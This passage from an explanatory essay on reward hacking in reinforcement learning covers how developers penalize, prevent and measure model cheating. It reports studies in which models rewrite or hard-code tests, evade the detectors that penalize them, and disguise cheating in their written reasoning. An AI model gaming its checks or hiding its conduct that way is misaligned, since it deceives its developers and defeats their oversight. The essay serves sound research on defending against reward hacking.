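A failed honest attempt usually earned 0.5, so training favored cheating over failing. By Becker's reasoning, the penalty had to exceed the gain from cheating divided by the chance of being caught, 3 / 0.9, or about 3.3 points. A penalty of 4 would have lowered the expected reward for cheating to −0.1, but it would also have penalized honest attempts more heavily when the detector flagged them by mistake.

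Each condition had only three runs, and the results varied widely. Detectors that read the model's internal signals looked especially promising, but the same researchers revised that finding in a follow-up, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026). The follow-up used ten runs per condition and a somewhat different set-up. This time, most runs learned to cheat despite a penalty, whether the detector read internal signals or was a judge model that read the code.

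The trained models had learned to exploit the detectors' consistent mistakes. Simulated detectors that made mistakes at random did at least as well as real detectors of equal or higher accuracy, because random mistakes have no pattern to exploit. A detector's accuracy before training is therefore a poor guide to how well a penalty based on it will work, as with the European fuel tests.

Wong and colleagues had more success after they used a more capable judge, set it to flag more responses and included easier tasks. In a medical chat task whose reward partly favored agreeing with patients, the improved penalty cut agreement with wrong diagnoses by 23 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without that bias. In a task that rewarded detailed biographies, hacking by inventing facts fell by 86 points.

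### Asking for the hack during training

In inoculation prompting, the developer still rewards the hack but asks the model to use it, or presents it as acceptable. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) explains that this ties the bad behavior to an unusual prompt, so training is less likely to strengthen it under ordinary prompts. One prompt in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) asks the model to cheat at every opportunity, giving the reason that this will help developers find weaknesses in the training environment.

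In Khalifa and colleagues' experiment, the method worked very well by this measure. The model cheated almost every time while the request was in the prompt and almost never after it was removed. But because the model now cheated on most training attempts, it got less practice at honest work.

*Steering RL Training* reports less reliable protection. After the researchers removed the request, some models rarely cheated, but others cheated almost every time. The most protective prompt described the loophole exactly, but it also damaged honest performance the most. Khalifa and colleagues used a similarly exact prompt, which may partly explain their better results. However, a developer who can describe a loophole that precisely can often close it instead.

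The method may be more useful against the spread of misconduct to other situations, which is what Anthropic researchers tested it for. How the developer conveys the message seems to matter, since *Shallow Beliefs* found that training a model on documents written to convey it did not protect against this spread.

Forbidding the hack is easier but has worked less well. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), prohibitions delayed and reduced cheating in four models but did not prevent it. When the prompt forbade the hack, the models' written reasoning often hid or disguised it. One model could identify the forbidden methods as reward hacks but described its own use of them as a way to prevent reward hacking.

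### Hacking that returns when honest reward is scarce

A hack can also disappear during training without any penalty and then come back. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on medium and hard programming problems and left the test function open to changes. Code that ran earned half a point, and passing every test earned 3 more. Both models went through the same three stages in each of five runs:

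- In roughly the first 10 steps, many attempts rewrote the tests, but the new tests contained checks that the model's own code failed.
- Up to about step 25, the models mostly stopped rewriting tests and tried to solve the problems, with little success.
- After that, rewriting returned and took over. The new tests merely printed results, so no program could fail them.

Training weakened the first kind of rewriting because it earned no reward, then strengthened the second kind because it earned more reward than honest attempts, which usually failed. This could happen without the model planning its retreat. A developer who checked the model at step 20 could easily have concluded that the problem had gone away.

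Wu and Tang tested this explanation in two ways. When they replaced the hard problems with easy ones, Phi kept solving problems without returning to hacking. Llama, which solved fewer of the easy problems, still returned to hacking. They then limited how many correct solutions could influence each update, with limits ranging from 50 down to 10 out of 256 attempts. The lower the limit, the sooner both models returned to hacking.

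Wong and colleagues found a similar effect in a larger comparison. Without a detector, all runs on their hard problem set learned to cheat, compared with 60% of runs on an easier set, where cheating also began about 70 steps later. The easier problems did not hold back learning, since models trained on them scored 4 percentage points higher on the same final test.

Part of the reason is that training reinforces a cheat less when more honest attempts also succeed. Suppose one of 16 attempts at a problem is a cheat that passes. If three honest attempts also pass, the cheat's advantage is about 1.7 after the algorithm divides by the spread of rewards. If eight honest attempts pass, the cheat's advantage is about 0.9, and training reinforces eight honest solutions along with the cheat.

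Honest success also determines how well a penalty works. Take the detector that is right 90% of the time, and suppose it wrongly penalizes one honest attempt in ten by 3 points. If the model solves a share q of the problems, then

expected reward for an honest attempt = 0.5 + 3q − 0.3 = 0.2 + 3q

Cheating earns 0.8 points on average, so honest work earns more only if q, the model's honest solve rate, is above 20%. Wong and colleagues' model initially solved about 20% of the hard set, 38% of a medium set and 49% of the easier set, so its honest attempts would have earned about 0.8, 1.3 and 1.7 points. Under the same penalty, honest work would have earned about as much as cheating on the hard problems and much more on the easier ones.

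These averages hide differences between problems, and GRPO compares only attempts at the same problem. If a model can never solve a particular problem, its success on other problems doesn't help it there. The developer of the invented coding agent should therefore start with tasks that the agent sometimes solves and add harder ones as it improves. Partial credit might also let honest work earn some reward, but when Wong and colleagues tried a reward with more intermediate steps, the results were unclear.

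### Correcting behavior or changing what pays

Baldo and colleagues respond to new hacks with continual correction. In *Alignment as Institutional Design*, Chai (2026) argues that AI developers rely too much on this approach. Chai compares it to running a city with no property rights or traffic laws, where police officers have to supervise every encounter. Supervisors can judge only the behavior they see, and supervision becomes harder to provide as AI agents take thousands of steps on their own. In a city with good institutions, people usually do better by cooperating than by cheating, so the police can concentrate on exceptions.

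Wu and Tang's results show how much such a change can achieve when the loophole is easy to close. They trained the same models with the test function editable and with it locked. They then gave every model a chance to cheat, and separately measured how many problems it could solve when cheating was impossible.

| Training condition | Phi: cheats when it can | Phi: solves honestly | Llama: cheats when it can | Llama: solves honestly |
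|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test function open, no remedy | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Open, penalty from a judge model | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Open, best penalty based on internal signals | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |
| Test function locked | 2.5% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 6.8% |

The models trained with the function locked cheated least and solved the most problems. Adding the best penalty to that training made almost no difference to honest performance, so false alarms do not explain why the penalized models solved fewer problems. More likely, those models spent part of their training on hacks instead of honest solutions. Wu and Tang say that restricting an agent's access is generally simpler than their method, which they tested in an open environment to study how hacking develops.

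The size of the penalty also made a large difference. Wu and Tang's best version multiplied the reward of a suspicious attempt by

1 − α × s

where s lies between 0.5 and 1 and is higher for more suspicious attempts. At α = 1, Phi still cheated 84% of the time, and at α = 2 the rate fell to 24.9%. The formula suggests why. With s at 0.73, a rigged pass worth 3.5 points still earns about 0.9 at α = 1, more than the half point for an honest failure. At α = 2, it loses 1.6 points.

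Locking a file supports Chai's general argument better than it supports Chai's own design, which changes the AI system internally. In that design, separate modules for exploration, reasoning, knowledge, rules and adaptation compete for computing resources. A module that helped invent a fact contradicting stored knowledge would receive fewer resources later. The argument is theoretical, and a module might learn to game the performance measure used to allocate resources. Chai also warns that the modules could settle on bland answers that avoid every penalty, which is a form of over-deterrence.

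Chai would use good structure to reduce the number of bad acts and keep correction for those the designer did not foresee. Wong and colleagues hold a similar view, that better detectors are no substitute for a carefully designed training environment. The practical disagreement with continual correction is therefore about where a developer should spend effort first.

### When to close the loophole, clean the data or use a penalty

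Closing the loophole is usually best when the hack uses something the agent does not need for its work. The coding agent often needs to edit tests, so its developer should not simply forbid editing them. The agent can edit its own copy of the tests while the developer computes the reward from a protected copy, so changing the tests no longer earns a reward.

Closing one loophole can still cause leakage, since the agent may hard-code the outputs instead. The developer could use hidden tests to remove the reward for that too. If both kinds of cheating disappeared and those runs were split among the other behaviors in their current proportions, the agent would work honestly in 86% of runs and give up in 14%. On tasks it cannot solve, however, the agent could only give up or fail.

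Cleaning the data is worth trying when the model learned the hack from examples and a reliable check can identify the bad ones. Khalifa and colleagues recommend it over a penalty in that case because the developer has to check each example only once, while a penalty requires checking every attempt throughout training.

| Situation | Remedy to try first | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| The hack uses access that honest work does not need | Remove the access or protect the scoring | Knowledge of the loophole |
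| The model copied the hack from examples | Remove those examples | A reliable check of each example, once |
| Blocking the hack would also block useful work, but a program can recognize it | A fixed penalty, with tasks the model can sometimes solve | A check of every attempt |
| The reward depends on a judgment of quality | Penalties that the developer keeps revising | A judge for every response and an outside measure of quality |

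In counseling or fiction, it may be impossible to close the loophole or clean the data. The loophole is the difference between what the reward model scores highly and what is good, so it can't be closed by locking a file. The policy also learns the hacks during reinforcement learning, so there may be no bad examples to remove. Training the reward model on better comparisons can help, but the repaired model in Baldo and colleagues' experiment still had weaknesses.

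Replacing the reward model with written criteria does not solve the problem either. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* tested this in medicine and science. Weak judges marked criteria as met when stronger judges said they were not. Even strong judges using the written criteria sometimes preferred responses that judges without the criteria rated worse overall.

A developer can try to remove the part of the reward that encourages hacking. The simplest repair method in *IR3* trains only on the part of the reward that appears to reflect quality, and another also subtracts the part that appears to reflect hacking. Both methods depend on separating the two parts correctly. If the analysis misclassifies a useful quality, such as warmth, as hacking, the first method stops rewarding it and the second penalizes it.

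## Testing whether a penalty worked

A developer who counts only the penalized act cannot tell whether the penalty worked, because the model may have replaced that act with something just as harmful. A fair test compares models trained with and without the penalty and counts every harmful act the developer can name, penalized or not. Below, "training run" means the process that produces one model, and "attempt" means one try by that model at one task.

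### Listing and measuring the acts

The developer starts by listing the harmful acts and measuring how often the agent does each one before training. The list should include loopholes that no penalty will cover, since the agent may switch to them. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained coding models on a reward with three known loopholes: an object that tests as equal to any value, an early exit from the program, and a change to a configuration file. When they blocked some, the models switched to whichever still earned a reward.

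Such a list can be long. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of loophole. The easiest to exploit requires only a particular comment in the code. In one of the harder ones, the agent's program changes the inputs the checker uses to compute the right answers.

The developer should put each attempt in exactly one category, with a separate category for attempts that both edit the tests and hard-code the outputs, and an "other" category for attempts that fit nowhere else. The developer should separately count useful acts that the penalty might discourage, such as adding good tests.

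### Training with and without the penalty

Next, the developer trains copies of the same starting model under several conditions, or arms. One arm has no penalty, and the others have penalties of different sizes. For the hypothetical coding agent, the penalties could be 4, 10 and 40, ranging from mild to large enough to stop nearly all test editing. The developer repeats the training in each arm with several random seeds, which are numbers that fix chance elements such as the order of the tasks.

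The arm without a penalty is necessary because training changes behavior even without one. Suppose hard-coding makes up 10% of attempts before training, 15% after training without a penalty, and 30% after training with one. The penalty adds 15 percentage points, but someone who compared the penalized model only with the untrained one would attribute 20 to it.

Police analysts use a comparison area for the same reason. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Formulas for the WDQ and TNE to Measure Displacement and Diffusion* gives a calculation for police action that may push crime into a surrounding "buffer" area:

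crimes prevented = (expected − actual crimes in the target area) + (expected − actual crimes in the buffer area)

The expected number is the earlier count, scaled by the change in the comparison area. Suppose burglaries fall from 100 to 60 in the target area and rise from 50 to 70 in the buffer area. If the comparison area's count didn't change, the police prevented 20 burglaries overall. If it fell by 10%, the expected counts are 90 and 45, and the police prevented only 5.

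Wong and colleagues also compared their penalized models with two other baselines, the model before training and a model trained with the loophole closed. The second baseline shows how well the model could have learned to perform without exploiting the loophole. They counted a training run as a failure if the rate of correct answers fell below half its original level, so a penalty that made the model useless could not count as a success.

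Testing several penalty sizes is worthwhile because behavior may not change smoothly with the size. The best penalty that Wu and Tang tested worked far better at a weight of 2 than at 1, but increasing the weight further helped little. With another version, which subtracted a fixed amount, the share of problems solved was highest at a weight of 2 and lower at 5. A developer who tried only a weight of 1 would have dismissed the best penalty, and one who tried only 5 would have underestimated the fixed-amount version.

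### Scoring with a separate detector

The developer should score the trained models with a detector that wasn't used in training, since a model may have learned to evade the one that penalized it. In Wong and colleagues' coding experiments, 5% of cheats came with an explanation after the code when there was no judge model, compared with 29% when a judge model penalized cheating. The judge was slightly less accurate on cheats with such explanations.

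For code, hidden tests can provide the separate check. But a program that passes the visible tests and fails the hidden ones may just have a bug. To tell bugs from cheating, Khalifa and colleagues had a judge model look for signs of cheating, such as values copied from the visible tests. Its agreement with human verdicts ranged from 0.60 to 0.81, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

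Even a separate detector can bias the result. Suppose it misses half of all hard-coding in every arm. A rise from 15% to 30% would look like a rise from 7.5% to 15%, which would halve the estimated diversion share. The developer would then use the earlier formula to set the penalty on test editing at 7 instead of 4. To correct for this, the developer can read a random sample of attempts and estimate the detector's miss rate.

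### Calculating diversion and total harm

Suppose a very large penalty stops the coding agent from editing tests, and the deterred attempts spread proportionally across its other behaviors, as in the earlier calculation.

| Result | No penalty | Very large penalty | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits the tests | 50% | 0% | −50 points |
| Hard-codes the outputs | 15% | 30% | +15 points |
| Works honestly | 30% | 60% | +30 points |
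| Gives up | 5% | 10% | +5 points |
| Average harm per attempt | 8 | 6 | −25% |

A developer who tracked only test editing would report complete success, yet three-quarters of the harm remains.

Conlon and Mortimer (2021), in *Empirical Properties of Diversion Ratios*, explain how economists estimate switching between competing products. The same calculation works here:

diversion share = rise in the substitute / fall in the target

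For hard-coding, the share is 15 / 50 = 0.30. The shares for honest work and giving up are 0.60 and 0.10, so the three add up to 1. If they added up to 0.8, the remaining fifth of the deterred attempts would have gone to "other", and the developer should read those attempts.

The estimate is reliable only if the arms are alike except for the penalty and the penalty noticeably reduces the target act. The estimate divides by that reduction, so when the reduction is tiny, random variation can produce a large share. The penalty also must not act directly on the substitute. If the training detector mistakes some hard-coding for test editing, for example, the penalty will discourage hard-coding too, and the estimate will be lower than with an accurate detector.

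The diversion share can also depend on the size of the penalty. Conlon and Mortimer show that a small price rise and the removal of a product affect different mixes of customers, who may have different second choices. In one set of car data, estimates based on removing a car put the share of buyers who would choose none of the other cars around 30% lower than estimates based on a small price rise.

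The same problem arises in the earlier example, where half the coding tasks are easy and half are difficult. A small penalty deters about as many edits on easy tasks as on difficult ones, and 45% of the deterred edits become hard-coding. A penalty large enough to stop all editing mostly affects difficult tasks, where most of the edits were, and the share that becomes hard-coding rises to 60%. Deterring edits adds harm once that share passes 50%, so a developer who tested only the large penalty would give up on penalties altogether, even though a small one would do some good.

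Finally, the developer should measure success on ordinary tasks with the loopholes closed, so that cheating cannot raise the score, and check whether the agent still adds useful tests. In the table, honest work doubles, but as calculated earlier, this penalty is still worse than none if the developer counts the full loss of reward and KL cost.

### How many attempts to score

Small samples can give misleading results. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, describes an evaluation whose ranking changed when the number of samples rose from 36 to 500.

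Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give a standard formula for comparing two rates. With 5% significance and 80% power, it becomes

attempts per arm = 7.85 × [p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the substitute's rates without and with the penalty. A significance level of 5% means a 5% chance of a false alarm if the penalty has no effect. Power of 80% means an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. For a rise in hard-coding from 15% to 30%, the formula gives

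7.85 × (0.1275 + 0.21) / 0.0225 ≈ 118

or about 120 attempts per arm. A rise from 1% to 2% needs about 2,300, although the rate doubles in both cases. The smaller rise can still matter. If an act does 200 units of harm, an increase of 1 percentage point would cancel the entire 2-unit reduction in the table.

Testing many acts requires larger samples. If 20 acts are each tested at the 5% significance level, one on average will appear to change even if the penalty affected none of them. A common correction divides the 5% by the number of acts, which raises the sample for the first example from about 120 to about 225.

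Measuring a diversion share also takes more attempts than detecting a rise. With 120 attempts per arm, the 95% confidence interval around a share of 0.30 runs from about 0.10 to 0.50, so the best penalty on test editing could be from 0 to 8. Narrowing that range to 3–5 would take about 1,900 attempts per arm.

### Why variation between seeds raises the numbers

These figures assume that the attempts are independent, but attempts by the same trained model are not. If one training run happens to discover hard-coding early, the resulting model may hard-code on many tasks. Naqvi and colleagues, who write for researchers in medical education, describe the same problem with students who share a classroom. The sample has to grow by a factor called the design effect:

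design effect = 1 + (attempts per training run − 1) × ICC

The ICC (intracluster correlation) is the share of total variation that comes from differences between training runs. If it is 0.1 and the developer scores 40 attempts from each training run, the design effect is 1 + 39 × 0.1 = 4.9. The developer then needs about 590 attempts per arm instead of 120, which requires 15 training runs per arm.

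Scoring more attempts per training run doesn't make up for having too few runs. With an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.1, three training runs can never provide more information than 30 independent attempts, however many attempts the developer scores.

The ICC may be much higher than 0.1, because some training runs learn a hack and others never do. Wong and colleagues therefore used ten seeds per condition and reported the share of training runs that ended in hacking. If each training run counts as one observation, the formula for two rates gives about 12 runs per arm to detect a fall in that share from 80% to 30%, and about 80 to detect a fall to 60%. The formula is only a rough guide for samples as small as 12.

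With few training runs, a developer can compare their average scores directly. *Shallow Beliefs* compared four training runs in one condition with five in another, and all four had higher misconduct scores than any of the five. There are 126 ways to divide nine scores into groups of four and five, so this result would occur by chance once in 126 times, or 0.8% of the time. With three training runs in each condition, there are only 20 ways to divide the scores, so even a perfect separation in the expected direction would occur by chance 5% of the time.

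Small losses on ordinary tasks are especially hard to detect. If success rates vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the developer needs about 16 runs with the penalty and 16 without it to detect a loss of 5 points, and about 99 of each to detect a loss of 2. A developer who cannot do that many runs should report the largest loss consistent with the results, not claim that there was none.

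### Testing where the penalty did not apply

A remedy can also appear to work because the developer tests the model in too few situations. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found this with three common remedies for emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, starts to misbehave in unrelated conversations.

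The first remedy mixed harmless examples into the bad training data, the second trained the model on harmless examples afterwards, and the third used inoculation prompting or a similar change to the training prompts. Dubiński and colleagues asked the models eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck, and sampled 100 answers to each. They asked the questions both normally and with a cue that resembled the training data. For models trained on insecure code, one cue was an instruction to write the answer inside a Python template. Most experiments used between 3 and 10 seeds.

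| Training and remedy | Model | Misaligned answers to ordinary questions | Misaligned answers with a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisonous fish recipes (20%) mixed with harmless recipes | GPT-4o | 0% | 1.4–8.7% on three sea-themed questions |
| Insecure code (20%) mixed with harmless chats | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Insecure code (20%) mixed with harmless chats | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
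| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | GPT-4o | near 0% | 0.41% |
| Insecure code that users requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | near 0% | 7.1% |

A developer who tested only with ordinary questions would have concluded that all these remedies had worked. Some cues that triggered misaligned answers were also harmless in themselves. The model trained on poisonous fish recipes gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

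Inoculation prompting produced less predictable triggers. In one experiment, the training data taught GPT-4.1 to answer as Hitler when a question used a particular format, and the inoculation prompt told it to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. When tested with that format but without the prompt, the models rarely called themselves Hitler, whereas models trained without inoculation did so 31% of the time. With the prompt restored, the rate was close to 100%. Even telling the model not to adopt an unexpected character could trigger the persona. When the prompt asked the model to be funny, models from some seeds never claimed to be Hitler, while models from others did so in up to 90% of answers. Testing only one seed could therefore have suggested either that this prompt triggers the persona or that it doesn't.

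The remedies still often reduced misbehavior when a cue was present. The problem was also smaller when the training data came from the model itself. In another experiment, when the exact inoculation prompt was restored, 11.6% of GPT-4.1's answers were misaligned after training on its own responses, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's. All these experiments trained models to imitate examples, without a penalty or reinforcement learning, so the rates do not predict how a penalized coding agent would behave.

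A penalty could still leave the same kind of gap, because training applies it only to certain tasks. Suppose the coding agent learns to leave test files alone in Python projects, which the detector covers, but still edits tests in half its attempts at other projects. If those projects make up 10% of its work, it edits tests in 5% of all attempts. A test on Python projects would find no edits, however many seeds or attempts it used.

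Two reinforcement learning experiments tested remedies in other contexts. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model trained without a remedy cheated 49.8% of the time under the prompt used in training and 53.6% under a prompt that forbade cheating. A remedy that kept the model's responses to a default prompt close to those of the original model reduced cheating to almost zero under all four prompts tested.

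Khalifa and colleagues tested their penalties on programming problems outside the training task. As the penalty increased, the share of passing solutions that involved cheating fell from 38% to 15% on one benchmark and from 14% to 3% on another. Models had learned in training to override the test, but on the first benchmark they hard-coded answers to the visible tests instead. A developer therefore needs to measure every listed act in each context, because a model may cheat in a different way from the one penalized.

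The coding agent should be tested with programming languages and folder layouts that the detector never covered, and with prompts that resemble any earlier training in which cheating earned a reward. It should also be tested with prompts that forbid cheating and prompts that invite it.

Briefly training a copy of the model without the penalty is another useful test. When Beigi and colleagues replaced the reward that had three loopholes with a correct one, visible cheating fell, but it returned quickly once they restored the flawed reward. If cheating also returns when a penalty is removed, the developer should expect it to return in any later training without the penalty.

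### Acts that nobody has listed

No such test can rule out that a penalty increased some harmful act nobody thought to list. Diversion shares can add up to 1 even when this happens, because an unlisted act may be counted in the wrong category. For example, if an agent writes a correct program but copies a customer's password into a log file, the developer may count the attempt as honest work.

Hidden tests can catch wrong code whatever trick produced it, but they miss harm done by an agent whose code is correct. People can look for other harm by reading random attempts without a list of acts to check for. If they find nothing new in 300 attempts, an unlisted act they would have recognized probably occurs in less than 1% of similar attempts. This estimate does not cover acts they would not recognize or situations outside the sample.

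The developer can check how well this reading works by leaving some known acts off the reviewers' list and counting how many of them the reviewers find. Leaving out examples can also test how far cheating spreads. EleutherAI trained models on examples of 13 of 26 kinds of loophole and tested them on the other 13. Without being asked to cheat, GPT-OSS 20B exploited the new loopholes in about 25% of cases and Qwen 3 32B in fewer than 5%, so a result for one model may not hold for another. But the researchers had designed all 26 kinds, and loopholes that nobody has thought of may be harder to find.

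### Choosing the next step

If results vary so much between training runs in the same arm that the penalty could have either reduced or increased total harm, the developer should add more runs before deciding. Otherwise, the developer can use the results to decide what to change. For the coding agent, hard-coding rose while total harm fell, so the developer should lower the penalty on test editing to about 4 or, better, find a way to penalize hard-coding too.

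| Pattern of results | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The target act and total harm fall, substitutes do not rise, and ordinary work is as good as before | Honest work replaced the target act | Keep the penalty and repeat the test after further training |
| The target act falls and a substitute rises, but total harm falls | Some of the deterred acts became the substitute | Resize the penalty using the diversion share, or widen coverage to the substitute |
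| The target act falls, but total harm stays the same or rises | The substitute does as much damage as the target act did | Widen coverage; if that is impossible, try a smaller penalty, and drop it if harm still does not fall |
| The target act hardly changes at any penalty size | The expected penalty is too small, or the agent has no honest alternative | Raise the penalty or check more often, and add tasks the agent can sometimes solve; drop the penalty if neither helps |
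| The training detector finds less cheating, but the separate detector does not | The agent learned to avoid the training detector | Improve the detector |
| Many cases fall just below the threshold for a check, as a bunching test can show | The agent learned where the threshold is | Replace the threshold with random checks |
| Total harm falls, but the agent solves fewer ordinary tasks or adds fewer useful tests | The detector flags good work, or the penalty is too large | Improve the detector or reduce the penalty |
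| The target act disappears in penalized contexts but remains common elsewhere | The agent learned to avoid the act only where the penalty applied | Widen coverage to those contexts and test again in new ones |
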